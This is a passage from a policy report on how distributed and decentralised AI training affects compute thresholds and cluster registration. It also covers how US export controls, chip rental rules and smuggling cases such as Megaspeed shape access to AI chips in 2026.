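where θ_old is the shared model at the start of the round and θ_m is the copy at site m after its 500 steps. Suppose one parameter starts at 1.00 and four sites end up with 0.90, 0.94, 0.88 and 0.92. The average difference is 0.09, so plain averaging would set the parameter to 0.91. DiLoCo also carries over some of the movement from earlier rounds, a technique called momentum, because Douillard and colleagues found that plain averaging worked poorly.

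The main test trained a model with 150 million parameters across eight sites. The model reached a perplexity (a measure of prediction error, where lower is better) of 15.02, compared with 15.30 for an ordinary run that took the same time and compute but communicated 500 times as often.

Later versions also send less data in each exchange. Sites can send the model in pieces while they continue training, round the numbers to a few bits, or send only the largest changes. In the last case, each site saves the rest and adds them to later updates, so small changes are eventually sent too.

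In *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly*, Charles, Teston and colleagues (2025) simulated how fast the links between sites would have to be to train a model the size of Llama 3.1 405B. To keep the chips computing at least half the time, ordinary training needs 126.5 gigabits per second, while DiLoCo needs 2 if the sites exchange updates every 100 steps and 0.7 if they do so every 300.

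The original DiLoCo makes every site wait for the slowest one. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard, Rush and colleagues, 2026) removes that requirement. Its coordinator waits for a minimum number of sites to report, gives the others a short grace period, and then proceeds, giving more weight to sites that have processed more text. If one site breaks down, the others continue, and the failed site catches up when it returns. *Factored Gossip DiLoCo*, a method presented at a 2026 machine learning conference, relaxes the process further by letting the sites' copies of the model agree only approximately, though its tests covered only models of up to about a billion parameters.

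### What extra sites cost in quality

Copies that train separately drift apart, and averaging them loses some of what each has learned. Charles and colleagues measured this by training models of several sizes both with ordinary methods and with DiLoCo, on the same amount of text. The table gives the change in loss compared with ordinary training, so a positive number means a worse model.

| Model size | 2 copies | 4 copies | 8 copies |
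|---|---|---|---|
| 35 million parameters | +0.7% | +2.0% | +3.9% |
| 550 million | +0.2% | +0.7% | +1.7% |
| 2.4 billion | −0.1% | +0.3% | +1.1% |
| 10 billion | −0.2% | +0.3% | Not reported |

Training with more copies of the model makes the result worse, though less so for larger models. With four copies, however, the penalty was no smaller at 10 billion parameters than at 2.4 billion, so it may not keep shrinking as models grow. With a single copy, DiLoCo slightly outperformed ordinary training at every size, which suggests that the penalty comes from dividing the work rather than from the method itself.

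Loss falls so slowly with compute that making up for a 1 percent increase takes a lot of extra compute. Epoch AI calculates from these results that going from one site to eight is like dividing the training compute by 1.5. Extending the same trend to 10,000 sites gives a factor of six, but that is a very long extrapolation, since the experiments stopped at eight sites.

This loss of efficiency makes a compute threshold slightly stricter for runs spread over many sites. If the factor of six is right, a developer using 10,000 sites would need 6 × 10^26 FLOP to match a model that takes 10^26 FLOP in one data centre, and all of it would count towards the legal threshold.

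### One company with several data centres

Kryś and colleagues distinguish distributed training from decentralised training, which policy discussions often confuse. In distributed training, one organisation runs the job across data centres it owns or rents. In decentralised training, many independent owners contribute computers, usually over the internet. Their methods overlap, but they cause different problems for a regulator.

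Large companies spread training out mainly because they can't get enough electricity in one place. Kryś and colleagues list GPT-4.5 and Gemini 1.5 among the models trained across several data centres. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* reports that Nvidia tested the approach on a 340-billion-parameter model, using two data centres 1,000 kilometres apart.

The same analysis sketches a far larger system, with 23 sites near American gas power plants that have spare capacity. Together the sites would draw 10 gigawatts and could complete a run of 5 × 10^28 FLOP in about 100 days. With 4,800 kilometres of dedicated fibre, they could exchange updates after every batch, as in ordinary training, and the run would take at most five days longer than at a single site. The network would cost about $410 million, less than 1 percent of what the data centres would cost to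 build. Epoch AI still expects companies to prefer single large sites as long as they can power them, because one site is simpler to build and run.

Google developed Decoupled DiLoCo to make training more reliable. If each chip fails once a year, a cluster of 1.2 million chips has a failure about every 26 seconds. In simulations with that failure rate, ordinary training spent 58 percent of the cluster's time on useful work, even with software that could continue on fewer chips. With Decoupled DiLoCo and eight groups, the figure was 88 percent. The real experiments used only thousands of chips.

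Models in those experiments performed about as well as models trained the ordinary way. With the failure pattern of 1.2 million chips, a 5-billion-parameter model averaged 69.8 percent on text tests, compared with 69.7 percent for ordinary training. Results were similarly close for models of up to 9 billion parameters. Google DeepMind (2026) also reports training a 12-billion-parameter model across four American regions over links of 2 to 5 gigabits per second, which existing connections between data centres can provide.

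A training threshold still works when one company trains a model across several sites, because it counts all the compute used, wherever the chips were, and the developer is a known company with records. Rules that apply to a cluster are more vulnerable. President Biden's reporting duty applied to machines in a single data centre with fast links between them. When a company can train one model across four regions over ordinary links, that definition covers only part of the hardware it can use for a run.

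### Many owners and one model

In March 2026, Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026), in *Covenant-72B*, described what they called the largest decentralised pretraining run up to then. The model has 72.7 billion parameters and trained on about 1.1 trillion tokens. By the 6ND formula, that comes to

6 × (7.27 × 10^10) × (1.1 × 10^12) = 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP

Anyone with suitable hardware could join, and a blockchain-based system rewarded participants for useful work. The organisers had to assume that some would cheat, so software called a validator tested a sample of the updates, checking how much each one improved the model's predictions. It also compared the improvement on the participant's assigned text with the improvement on other text. A participant who had copied someone else's update, or hadn't done the assigned work, would tend to fail the second test.

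Each round used updates from at most 20 participants, and from 16.9 on average. At least 70 took part over the whole run. Every participant needed at least eight Nvidia B200 chips, which ruled out volunteers with only laptops. Participants trained for 20 minutes, then spent about 70 seconds exchanging compressed updates, so their chips were busy 94.5 percent of the time. In INTELLECT-1, an earlier run over the internet, the figure was about 82 percent with a much smaller model.

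Covenant-72B scored 67.1 percent on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, compared with 65.6 for Llama 2 70B, which Meta trained conventionally on nearly twice as much text. On HellaSwag, a test of common sense, it scored 80.6, compared with 84.3 for Llama 2. These results are respectable for the method, but the comparison is with a model released in 2023.

| Training run | Parameters × tokens | Compute (FLOP) | Times below 10^25 | Times below 10^26 |
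|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decoupled DiLoCo, largest test in the paper by compute | 5 billion × 1 trillion | 3 × 10^22 | 330 | 3,300 |
| INTELLECT-1 | 10 billion × 1 trillion | 6 × 10^22 | 170 | 1,700 |
| Consilience, first run | 40 billion × 1.2 trillion | 2.9 × 10^23 | 35 | 350 |
| Covenant-72B | 72.7 billion × 1.1 trillion | 4.8 × 10^23 | 21 | 210 |

Google chose how much to spend on the Decoupled DiLoCo experiment, so the figure is weak evidence of how large a run Google could do. The internet projects, however, are constrained by hardware. Kryś and colleagues estimated in 2025 that the leading startups in the field had raised about $145 million in total. Anthropic spent nearly 70 times as much on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026 alone.

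None of the internet training runs in the table comes near the compute threshold of any law in force. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) drafts a treaty with much lower limits. It would ban training above 10^24 FLOP and require approval and monitoring above 10^22. Covenant-72B used about half the compute at which the ban would start, and 48 times the amount that would require approval.

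### How soon internet runs could reach the thresholds

The compute used in the largest decentralised runs has grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI, compared with fivefold for frontier training. In December 2025 the largest decentralised runs were about 1,000 times smaller than the largest frontier runs. If both trends continued, decentralised training would catch up in about five and a half years. Epoch AI doesn't expect it to catch up this decade.

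The problem could arise much sooner under a law with a fixed threshold, because a training run over the internet can cross 10^25 FLOP while remaining far behind the frontier. Starting from Covenant-72B in March 2026, growth of 20-fold a year would take the largest internet run past 10^25 FLOP around March 2027 and past 10^26 around the end of that year. Recent growth seems slower, at roughly fivefold a year, since Covenant-72B used eight times the compute of INTELLECT-1, which appeared about 15 months earlier. At that rate, internet runs would reach 10^25 FLOP in early 2028 and 10^26 in mid-2029. Two runs are too few to establish a trend, so either set of dates could be well off.

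Epoch AI considers bandwidth unlikely to be the limit and is less sure that decentralised projects can gather enough chips. Its two comparisons point to very different ceilings:

- Folding@home, a volunteer project that simulated proteins, reached a peak of 2.4 × 10^18 operations per second. Over 100 days that would add up to about 2 × 10^25 FLOP.
- The machines that run Bitcoin cost about $30 billion. The same money spent on AI hardware could pay for a run of about 3 × 10^27.

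The Folding@home figure is probably too high, because the computers would have to sustain their combined peak speed for the entire run. At 25 percent of that speed, the run would total about 5 × 10^24 operations, below the European threshold. Kryś and colleagues also warn that protein simulation is very different from AI training. The Bitcoin comparison depends on people having a financial reason to join. This is plausible, since Covenant-72B paid its participants, but Bitcoin miners built up their hardware over many years.

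Reinforcement learning may be easier to spread across sites than pretraining. Much of the work is having the model generate answers, and the computers doing this don't have to exchange data with one another. Prime Intellect, the company behind INTELLECT-1, used more than 800 machines in this way to further train an existing model. The resulting model, INTELLECT-2, seemed to do worse than the model it started from on some independent tests, though Kryś and colleagues say decentralisation may not have been the cause.

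### Whether thresholds still hold

In autumn 2024, the policy writer Dean Ball argued that decentralised training could make compute thresholds ineffective. His article *Decentralized Training and the Fall of Compute Thresholds*, published in his newsletter Hyperdimensional, focuses on rules that would require data centres to check the identity of any customer renting enough compute for a large run. Each data centre sees only its own share of the work, so a run spread over several might never trigger a check. Ball accepted thresholds as a temporary way to get the largest companies talking to the government, but did not expect them to last.

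Ball acknowledged what was then unknown, including whether one training run could use data centres with different owners or different kinds of chips. Both have since been demonstrated at small scale. Covenant-72B was trained on hardware from many owners, and Google trained a model on two types of its own chips at once, with results about as good as when every group of chips waited for the slowest. As Ball pointed out, almost everyone in the field gains from such research, so it was likely to advance.

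Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet* (2025) presents the opposite view, mainly from the researchers Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz. They argue that spreading chips across sites doesn't make them easier to acquire. Only around a dozen companies own enough data centres to train a frontier model, even across several locations, and a government could track their chip purchases. Companies that rent out chips know who their large customers are.

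Hardware costs support Heim and Pilz at the higher thresholds. Completing 10^26 FLOP in 90 days takes about 50,000 H100s, which would cost $1.5 billion at the $30,000 per chip that Baker and colleagues assume. Completing 10^25 FLOP in the same time takes about 5,000 chips, or $150 million. It is hard to believe that anyone could buy 50,000 chips without the manufacturer noticing. But 500 chips, costing $15 million, would be enough to break a ban at 10^24 FLOP, and many organisations can afford that.

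One of their supporting arguments has weakened. They expected a hidden network of small data centres to need so much new fibre that the construction would reveal it. That is true of designs that exchange updates after every batch, but Google's 12-billion-parameter model needed only the kind of connection that data centres already have. A frontier model would need more bandwidth, and nobody has publicly shown how much.

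A 2026 modelling study, *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, finds that dispersed hardware could in principle carry out runs above existing thresholds, at extra cost. Ansari warns that if distributed training keeps scaling, large runs could stop being physically detectable within a decade.

Heim and Pilz make the stronger case on the training thresholds now in law, since the companies that can reach 10^26 FLOP are few and well known. Ball makes the stronger case against identity checks that cover one data centre at a time, and against any ban set so low that a modest number of chips could breach it. Distributed training weakens export controls least. Kryś and colleagues expect these controls to remain useful because low-communication training changes where the chips can be but doesn't reduce the number a developer needs.

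### Registering clusters by memory as well as speed

A rule that requires owners to register clusters must define a cluster, and most definitions use computing speed. The treaty that Scher and colleagues drafted, for example, would ban clusters with more computing capacity than 16 H100s outside monitored facilities. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* recommends thresholds for memory as well as compute, and Barnett suggests a maximum amount of memory for unmonitored clusters. A memory limit equivalent to 16 H100s would be 1,280 gigabytes.

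In DiLoCo, every site holds a full copy of the model, along with the extra numbers that training software keeps for each parameter. A slow site can compensate by running for longer, but a site with too little memory can't. A memory limit therefore restricts the size of model that unregistered sites can train together, however many there are.

Eight B200 chips have roughly 1,400 gigabytes of memory and the speed of about 18 H100s, so every Covenant-72B participant's hardware would have exceeded both limits. The memory limit matters for older or cheaper chips, which may be slow but still have a lot of memory. Google's experiments with mixed hardware suggest that such chips can contribute to a modern training run, so a register that includes only the newest chips would miss useful capacity.

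Memory is also easy to check. It is a fixed property of the chip, and Barnett notes that only a handful of suppliers make the high-bandwidth kind that AI chips use. Kryś and colleagues suggest that export controls could also put more emphasis on memory and on the links between chips in the same machine.

The main drawback of a memory rule is that it covers many people who aren't training anything. For example, the open-weight model Kimi-K3 takes up about 2,800 gigabytes of memory, so any company that runs it on its own machines would exceed a limit of 1,280 gigabytes. If the rule only requires registration, the company would just have to fill in a form. Under a ban on large unmonitored clusters, like the one Scher and colleagues propose, it would have to move its chips to a monitored facility, which is a heavy burden for a business that only wants to answer its customers' questions.

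A memory limit also relies on every site needing a whole copy of the model. Pluralis, another startup, has trained models of around 8 billion parameters with different parts of each model on different computers. If that became practical for much larger models, limiting memory at each site would achieve less.

### Other ways to adapt

The simplest change is to count hardware by owner instead of by building. A company with 100,000 H100s would then report them whether they were in one data centre or ten. For rented chips, cloud providers would have to share information about large customers, as Heim and Pilz recommend. Sharing customer data between competitors raises privacy and antitrust problems, so the data would probably have to go through a government agency.

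Governments could also require smaller clusters to be registered. Barnett sees this as a fallback if a memory limit isn't enough, since it makes tracking harder and more intrusive. Internet providers could look for suspicious patterns in data traffic, though Barnett thinks competent adversaries might get around that. Intelligence agencies could also search for hidden runs directly. The 2026 modelling study recommends chip tracking, whistleblowing and forensic accounting, which could expose spending on unregistered chips.

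Limits on the traffic leaving each part of a data centre now look less promising. The compression and schedule used for Covenant-72B would cut the traffic needed to train a 100-billion-parameter model from the usual 200 gigabytes per batch to an average of about 90 megabytes, over 2,000 times less. A limit strict enough to prevent such training might also interfere with ordinary business.

Decoupled DiLoCo makes it harder for inspectors to check a developer's reported run by repeating part of it, because the result depends on when each site reported during training. Google's system already logs these events so that its engineers can replay a run exactly. A regulator could require developers to keep such logs, which would make a distributed run about as easy to check as one in a single data centre.

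Projects that train models over the internet have so far been easy to find, because they recruit participants in public and publish their models. It may be unclear who is responsible for such a model, but a regulator could reasonably treat Covenant AI as the developer of Covenant-72B, because the company chose the model's design and data and changed the training settings partway through. Under the American state laws, its low revenue would probably put a startup like this in the lighter tier, even if a future run crossed 10^26 FLOP.

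That could change if projects succeed in removing the coordinator. Kryś and colleagues wrote in 2025 that no training system was fully decentralised yet, but that some developers were aiming for it. In such a network, participants' computers would organise the work among themselves, and nobody could shut it down by contacting one company. Kryś and colleagues also see benefits in decentralisation, such as training on private data that never leaves its owner and reducing the power of a few large firms. A government that wanted to keep those benefits could require whoever starts a large run to register as its developer before participants join from around the world.

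Barnett's plan for restraining AI goes further by restricting research into distributed training. Those restrictions would be difficult to justify to the companies doing the research. Google developed Decoupled DiLoCo to keep training going when chips fail, and other companies want similar methods because no single site can supply enough power.

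## Access to chips and cloud computing

A law that sets a compute threshold binds only developers within its jurisdiction. California and the EU can penalise companies that do business there, but they can do little about a laboratory in Beijing that trains a model with 10^26 FLOP and offers it only in China. Export controls are meant to stop that laboratory from getting enough chips to train the model, without placing any duties on the laboratory itself.

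Compute thresholds and export controls depend on each other. Companies under a strict threshold will complain that foreign rivals can carry on as before, and Barnett accepts that a country that slows AI development alone risks falling behind. The complaint is weaker if those rivals are short of chips. Export controls, like thresholds, become less effective as training becomes more efficient, because rivals then need fewer chips.

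Smuggling undermines both. Barnett points out that smuggled chips may leave no formal records for investigators to follow. A government that later wanted to register every large cluster would not know where those chips were.

### Few factories, many middlemen

TSMC makes Nvidia's chips in Taiwan with ASML's lithography machines. The chips also need high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips that sit beside the processor and feed it data. The main HBM suppliers are SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron. The finished chips then go to server makers, distributors, cloud companies and data-centre owners worldwide. Controls are therefore much easier to apply before a chip leaves the factory than after.

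Most of these factories are outside the United States, but the US government claims authority over foreign goods made with American technology under its "foreign direct product rule". The rule gives the government some control at three points in the supply chain.

**Design and fabrication.** A Chinese company that designs its own AI chip can't simply order it from TSMC, because chip factories must presume that an advanced processor is a restricted AI chip unless the designer meets certain conditions. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that a November 2026 rule gave designers fewer ways to overcome that presumption. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations writes in *After Jensen Huang’s Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (2026) that the rule restores a Biden-era restriction on Chinese shell companies having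 chips made at TSMC and Samsung. He says officials had not fully enforced the earlier restriction.

The United States added controls on high-bandwidth memory in December 2024, according to the law firm Squire Patton Boggs. The controls affect Chinese chipmakers as well as buyers of Nvidia chips, because processors made in China also need fast memory.

ASML doesn't sell its most advanced chipmaking machines to China. A bill before Congress, the MATCH Act, would also ban exports of its older immersion lithography machines, which can still make fairly advanced chips.

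These control points should last for some years. Barnett thinks it is unlikely that anyone will soon learn to make AI chips without enormous factories, because new manufacturing processes have historically taken decades to mature.

### How many chips a large run takes

To see what a number of chips can do in 100 days, multiply:

FLOP = chips × peak speed × utilisation × seconds

There are 8.64 million seconds in 100 days. For 10,000 H100s at 25 percent of their peak speed, the total is

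10^4 × (9.89 × 10^14) × 0.25 × (8.64 × 10^6) = 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP

or about twice the European threshold. At 15 percent utilisation the same chips would perform 1.3 × 10^25 operations, and at 35 percent, 3.0 × 10^25. The table works backwards from a target to the number of chips. It assumes 25 percent utilisation, a purchase price of $30,000 per chip and a rental price of $1.50 to $3 per hour, the figures that Baker and colleagues and Denain and Wu used.

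| Training run | H100s needed for 100 days | Cost to buy the chips | Cost to rent them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 FLOP | 470 | $14 million | $1.7–3.4 million |
| 10^25 FLOP | 4,700 | $140 million | $17–34 million |
| 10^26 FLOP | 47,000 | $1.4 billion | $170–340 million |

Renting chips for one training run costs roughly a tenth to a quarter as much as buying them. A control that covers sales but not rentals therefore leaves the cheaper option available.

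### Who has that many

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI can all afford training runs of 10^26 FLOP. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, enough to rent the chips for about 30 to 60 such runs. Much of the world's other AI compute belongs to cloud companies and other large technology firms, but Heim and Pilz count only around a dozen companies that own enough for a frontier run.

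Far more companies could rent enough chips for a training run of 10^25 FLOP than own that many. Many firms can afford the $30 million it costs, but a lack of expertise or of any reason to train such a model probably stops most of them. Chip owners are still a good place to apply a control, because renters have to go through them. According to Barnett, the vast majority of AI computing power is in relatively few large data centres.

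Parrack estimates that the United States leads China in chips by about nine to one. If that ratio is based on where chips are located, China's total excludes those that Chinese companies rent in other countries.

Even without those, China has many times the 47,000 chips needed for a 10^26 training run, though they belong to many different owners. Current export controls can't keep every Chinese developer below 10^26, but they can limit how many such runs Chinese companies do and how much compute those companies use for experiments beforehand.

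### What China may buy

Until January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the US Commerce Department that runs export controls, reviewed applications to sell advanced AI chips to China with a presumption of refusal. *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced that presumption with case-by-case review for Nvidia's H200, comparable chips and weaker ones. The change does not cover the newer Blackwell generation, which President Trump has ruled out selling to China.

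Under the Federal Register text, shipments of a product to China and Macau may not exceed half of what the manufacturer ships for use in the United States. Sales to China may not take factory capacity away from chips for American customers. The Chinese buyer must also screen its own customers so that prohibited organisations don't get remote access to the chips.

For every 100,000 H200s that Nvidia ships to American users, the cap would let it send 50,000 to China, if Commerce approved the licences. An H200 has the same peak speed as an H100 and more memory, so 50,000 of them could finish a run of 10^26 FLOP in under 100 days. The policy keeps China a generation behind and limits its total supply, but it still allows enough chips for training runs above every threshold now in law.

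In January 2025, just before leaving office, the Biden administration issued a much broader rule, the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have divided the world into tiers and required licences for chip exports almost everywhere. It would also have controlled exports of the parameters of some closed models trained with 10^26 operations or more, bringing a compute threshold into export law. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, and formally rescinded it on November 19, 2026.

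### Renting abroad

Until that November, a Chinese company that couldn't buy Nvidia's best chips could legally rent them in Malaysia or Thailand. *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes how this became a political problem after the strong results of Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 in July 2026. A senior White House official accused Moonshot of illegally obtaining banned Nvidia hardware and of using such chips remotely through an unnamed party in Thailand. Remote use of this kind was not a crime at the time.

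Within days, the Bureau's enforcement staff began listing the countries where Chinese firms rented chips. It was unclear whether the Bureau could restrict these rentals, because its powers concern the movement of physical goods. The House of Representatives had passed a bill to give it authority over remote access to chips, but the Senate had not.

The Bureau of Industry and Security acted without the new law by regulating the chips in the data centre instead of the cloud service. Its *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires anyone who exports or transfers advanced chips to get a licence if they know that the chips will go to a data centre supplying "significant" compute to companies headquartered, or with an ultimate parent, in China or another country under an American arms embargo. The requirement also applies when a data centre starts serving such customers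 after receiving the chips. Data centres that were already serving them have until February 17, 2027 to get a licence, or they risk losing access to future chips.

A second part of the rule requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, countries where the Bureau considers diversion likely. American companies building data centres in those countries are exempt if the exporter files reports.

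"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance (TPP). TPP multiplies a chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the length of the number format in bits. An H100 performs 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so its TPP is about 15,800 and the limit equals about 760 H100s. At 25 percent utilisation, they would perform 1.6 × 10^24 operations in 100 days.

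The limit for Chinese renters is therefore far stricter than any law on training in Europe or America. A company that stayed just below it would need about 20 months to reach 10^25 FLOP. DeepSeek reported training its V3 model on 2,048 H800s, an export version of the H100 with slower links between chips. A rented cluster of that size would be nearly three times the limit.

A company could try to rent 700 chips from each of seven data centres and link them with the low-communication training methods that Google and others have developed. The rule adds up compute across "linked data centers", which Morrison Foerster describes as facilities that share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. Seven sites under one operator could well qualify, but it is less clear that seven sites under unrelated operators would if only a customer's software connects them. Those operators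 might not know about each other.

The licence requirement has other, more obvious gaps. It doesn't apply to commercial recommender systems, which choose what to show people on shopping sites and social media. These can run on the same chips as language models, so somebody has to check that a Chinese technology company isn't using its recommendation cluster to train one. Chinese companies can also legally build data centres in the United States and use them from abroad, as Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026) point out in *No Red Flags*, an analysis by the research firm SemiAnalysis.

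Morrison Foerster adds that the rule makes "significant but contestable assertions" about whether earlier rental arrangements were legal, so companies may challenge it. Even so, it affected the market immediately. AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026) reports that SemiAnalysis has tracked $12.58 billion of AI cloud business delayed or cancelled by customers or providers since the rule appeared. At the rental costs in the table above, that sum would pay for about 37 to 74 training runs of 10^26 FLOP, though much of it was presumably meant for inference.

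### The rules and bills in December 2026

Several bills would make the controls stricter or harder to reverse. Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, reports that Senate Banking Committee chairman Tim Scott agreed on December 3 to attach three of them to the annual defence bill. His was the last approval the plan needed from a lawmaker, and Congress has passed the defence bill every year for more than half a century.

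| Measure | Effect | Status on December 5, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| H200 policy | Case-by-case licences for sales to China, up to half of American volume | In force since January 2026 |
| AI Diffusion Rule | Worldwide licensing of chips, controls on some model parameters | Never enforced; formally rescinded in November 2026 |
| Remote-access rule | Licence for data centres renting significant compute to Chinese companies | In force since November 19; existing providers have until February 17, 2027 |
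| Licences for five countries | Controls exports to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil | In force since November 19 |
| AI Overwatch Act | Bans Blackwell-class sales to China for at least 18 months | Due to join the defence bill |
| MATCH Act | Tightens controls on chipmaking equipment | House Foreign Affairs Committee has passed it; McGuire expects it to become law by the end of the year |
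| Chip Security Act | Requires a way to check whether exported chips have moved | House committee passed it in March 2026; under negotiation for the defence bill |
| Stop Stealing Our Chips Act | Rewards and protects people who report illegal exports | Senate passed it on May 20, 2026 and sent it to the House |

The AI Overwatch Act would write the current policy on Blackwell chips into law, so that the president couldn't relax it in a trade deal. It would not change the policy on the H200.

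The Chip Security Act would give the Commerce Department up to a year to require a "chip security mechanism" on exported chips. The department could choose location signals, inspections or other methods. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March. But Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor of the bill, discussed the technical details with Nvidia staff and recalled their reaction as "yeah, of course we can do this", though they never put it in writing, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026).

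Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, notes that the House committee's version of the bill provides only for "periodic" inspections, which need not be random. Rehman has no legal training, but the objection is reasonable, because an owner who knows when inspectors are coming can move the chips back beforehand.

The whistleblower bill has attracted less opposition, and the Senate passed it unanimously. Rocco says in *Senate Passes Bipartisan Stop Stealing our Chips Act* that it would offer financial awards, confidentiality and protection from retaliation. The bill covers only breaches of export law, so it would not help an engineer who knows that an employer has understated the compute used in a training run.

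### How many chips have leaked

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the Senate Banking Committee on December 3 that "regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it" (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). Huang had never acknowledged this before, according to NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026). He insisted that Nvidia had obeyed the law and blamed a supply chain too complicated to follow, saying the smuggling happens somewhere among "our customers' customers' customer".

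Senators repeatedly asked Huang how many chips had gone to Megaspeed, a company in Singapore, but he gave no number. McGuire considers the total number of diverted chips the most important thing the hearings could have established.

Nanos and colleagues give the largest public estimate, that more than 1.5 gigawatts' worth of restricted Nvidia chips ended up in China. The Amazon machine that Sastry and colleagues cite drew about 1.25 kilowatts per H100. At that rate, 1.5 gigawatts would power roughly 1.2 million H100s. Together they could perform 2.6 × 10^27 operations in 100 days, enough for about 25 training runs at the American threshold. Nobody in China controls all of these chips. But even if the estimate is ten times too high, 120,000 chips could complete two such runs in the same time.

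Trade statistics provide part of the evidence. China records imported servers by where they were made, while Taiwan records exported servers by where it sent them. If a server travels from Taiwan to Malaysia and on to China, China therefore counts it as an import from Taiwan, and Taiwan counts it as an export to Malaysia. Nanos and colleagues find that China reports importing 75 times more in servers from Taiwan, by value, than Taiwan reports exporting to China.

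Ordinary servers, which China may buy freely, fall under the same customs code and make up some of that gap. Nanos and colleagues argue that many of the machines must contain AI chips, because those arriving through Indonesia and Malaysia cost $350,000 to $450,000 each on average. They put the value visible in public statistics at about $11 billion or more in 2026. If a typical machine costs $400,000 and holds eight chips, that amount would buy about 220,000 chips, which would use about 0.3 gigawatts. The public data for 2026 account for about a fifth of the 1.5 gigawatts. The rest must come from earlier years or from the private sources that SemiAnalysis mentions, which outsiders can't check.

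The range is very wide, but even the lower end is large enough to matter. The estimate also leaves out chips that stayed in Malaysia while Chinese companies rented them.

### Megaspeed

Megaspeed is an example of how a company can pass the formal checks. According to McGuire, who draws on *New York Times* reporting, it became a certified Nvidia cloud provider in November 2023, four days after a new Singaporean company took ownership of it. Three weeks before that transfer, the Commerce Department had banned chip sales to companies headquartered in China, wherever they operated. Megaspeed had no customers and no experience running data centres, and it ended the year with $5.7 million in cash. It then won a commitment from Alibaba, raised billions of dollars and bought billions of dollars' worth of AI chips. The sellers didn't need a licence because the buyer was Singaporean on paper.

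Nvidia inspected some of the shipments. The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026), an Associated Press account, reports Huang as saying that the computers often sat in boxes for weeks or months and that Megaspeed seemed not to want Nvidia to look in all of them. Nvidia's top lawyer then put Megaspeed on a no-sale list. McGuire reports that Megaspeed kept receiving chips from Nvidia's other customers. One possible source is Aivres, the American affiliate of a blacklisted Chinese server maker. Aivres can buy chips without a licence because the controls don't cover sales to Chinese firms inside the United States.

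Nvidia says it has found no proof that Megaspeed smuggled chips to China, and the Justice Department is still investigating. Whatever it concludes, the case shows the risk of rules that rely on sellers to know their customers. A regulator enforcing a training threshold would face a similar problem if a developer spread its rentals among newly founded companies in several countries. The November rule does require exporters and data centres to investigate customers' direct and indirect ownership, which would make a shell company harder to set up if someone checks the answers.

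### Chips made in China

China can also get around the controls by making its own chips. In June 2025, Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce Department official in charge of export controls, told Congress that Huawei could make no more than 200,000 AI chips that year. If each were half as fast as an H100, the year's output would equal at most 100,000 H100s, or 5 to 7 percent of the number Nvidia expected to ship in 2024.

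A supply of 200,000 chips is small for a country but large for a single training run. If one developer ran them all together at 25 percent utilisation, it could perform 2.1 × 10^26 operations in 100 days. But many companies would share the chips, and most would also need some to serve their users. Kessler's figure is also a year and a half old, and Huawei has had strong reasons to expand since then.

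Chinese companies still rent Nvidia chips abroad, and smugglers bring more into China, which suggests that domestic chips don't yet meet the companies' needs. But the companies may also prefer Nvidia because their engineers know its software, so their demand for Nvidia chips doesn't show that they couldn't manage without them.

### What Chinese models show

Supporters of export controls say the controls keep down the number of organisations that can train powerful models. China does have a shortage of chips, and Chinese models have trailed the American frontier by about seven months on average since 2023. A government that wants to regulate frontier training has fewer developers to oversee than it would if anyone could buy a cluster of 100,000 Blackwell chips.

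Four years after the first export controls, a Chinese company came close to the frontier with Kimi K3, which it announced as an open-weight model. Export controls limit how many organisations can train such a model, but once the weights are public, anyone with a few dozen suitable chips can run it. A single rival that has enough compute and publishes its models can therefore undo much of the benefit of restricting the others' access to chips.

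A second view is that controls only delay rivals, while pushing them to use chips more efficiently and build their own supply. DeepSeek-V3 is the usual example. DeepSeek reported that the model uses 37 billion parameters for each token and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. By the 6ND formula, that is about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, a third of the European threshold. It's hard to say how much of that efficiency came from scarcity, because American companies with far more chips have also become much more efficient. Chinese developers also trained their models on the answers of American models, which saved compute in a way that chip controls could not have prevented.

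The evidence that controls encourage domestic supply is more direct. AIAIAI.FYI reports that SemiAnalysis expects Chinese laboratories may respond to the November rule by moving training to China and running finished models overseas. This would increase demand for Chinese chips and make large runs harder to monitor. Washington can press a Malaysian cloud company that depends on American chips to share its billing records, but it has no such leverage over a data centre in Inner Mongolia. The Bureau reviews licence applications case by case, so it could in principle approve some rentals on condition that the provider reports large training runs, which would keep those runs visible.

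A separate Chinese supply chain would also make a future international threshold harder to verify. Barnett's plan relies on tracking new chips at the few factories that make them, which would be much harder if production spread. Controls on high-bandwidth memory and lithography delay a separate Chinese supply chain, while controls on finished chips give China a stronger reason to build one.

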